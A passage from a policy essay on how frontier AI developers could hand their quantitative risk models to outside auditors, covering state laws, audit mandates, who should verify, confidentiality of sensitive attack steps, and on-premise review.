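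The Forum recommends that companies set out each step of an attack, state their assumptions, estimate the impact and consider linking each scenario to specific tests of the AI model. A company that does all this has the structure of a risk model and some of the documentation, but it still needs probabilities and a program to combine them.

A voluntary promise can also become binding. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and auditors in Illinois will check whether developers follow theirs. A developer that put the handover package in its framework would give outsiders a legal basis for expecting it. But the same laws give a cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible. In California, a developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

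Supporters of compulsory audits don't think promises are enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for not strongly requiring outside verification. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be both mandatory and independent. Their letter covers the testing of AI models and how companies develop them but includes no request for access to risk calculations, so audits of this kind could become law without anyone recomputing risk figures.

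People also disagree about who should do the auditing. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds to a similar plan by arguing that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

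For risk models, the government option looks better. Competing verifiers might be tempted to accept loose tolerances to keep their clients. A public body could also run every developer's model in the same engines and notice when two companies use very different numbers for the same attack. The NRC's SPAR programme is a precedent, although it covers far more sites than there are frontier AI developers.

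The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair objection to a law that names a particular file format or engine. It is a weaker objection to a rule requiring only that a qualified outsider be able to reproduce the published figure, since developers could comply using any software.

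### Reasons not to share the model

The most serious objection is that a good risk model could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to identify the steps at which an attacker most needs AI's help. A file that ranks these steps for a biological attack would be dangerous if an attacker obtained it.

But an engine can run a model without the steps' real names, as long as each step has a different name. The developer could replace "acquire the pathogen" with "step 1", keep the key and hand over the rest. An auditor could still do a rerun and a transfer, but couldn't rebuild the model or judge whether a step was missing. Somebody with security clearance would have to do that. Replacing experts' names in the same way would protect those who want to stay anonymous.

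Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A risk model doesn't contain the AI model's weights or training data. It might contain unpublished test results or information about safeguards, but auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements, and the Illinois law lets developers impose their own security protocols on the auditor. A stronger motive, which a developer is less likely to mention, might be that a precise figure is easier to criticise later than the word "moderate". California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which should cover an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

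An auditor may also lack the software needed to open a native file, and a developer usually can't give away copies of commercial software. The developer could buy the auditor a short licence or provide access to its own installation. AI risk models are simple enough that it would be better to use an open-source engine from the start. SaferAI doesn't have this problem because it owns the tool it built.

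The amount of work depends mainly on when it starts. Reconstructing an old model's settings and sources can take weeks, while saving them when the model is made takes minutes. Transferring a nuclear plant model with thousands of gates is a big job even with good preparation. For a chain of nine attack steps, most of the work would be in the partial rebuild and in obtaining new expert estimates.

If a developer won't release its risk model file, an auditor can examine it on the developer's premises. The EU Code already lists on-premise access as one way for outside evaluators to test an AI model, and the same would work for a risk model. The nuclear industry has similar worries about moving its models. Vedros and colleagues describe how Duke Energy, a US utility, developed a way to split PRA calculations among many servers but didn't use it because of concerns about cloud security.

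An auditor working on the developer's premises has to trust the developer's computer. As a precaution, the auditor can bring an independent engine and a few test models with known answers. If the attack example doesn't come out at 0.29, something is wrong with the setup. The auditor should also take away a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file, so that a later auditor can check that the version is the same.

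The other common answer is to give the risk model only to a regulator, which suits hazardous material best. This works only if the regulator has people who can run the model. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The Institute for Security and Technology says that checks by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would only be as strong as its capacity to carry them out. A regulator that must keep the risk model secret could still publish the version number, the engines it used and how far its figure was from the developer's.
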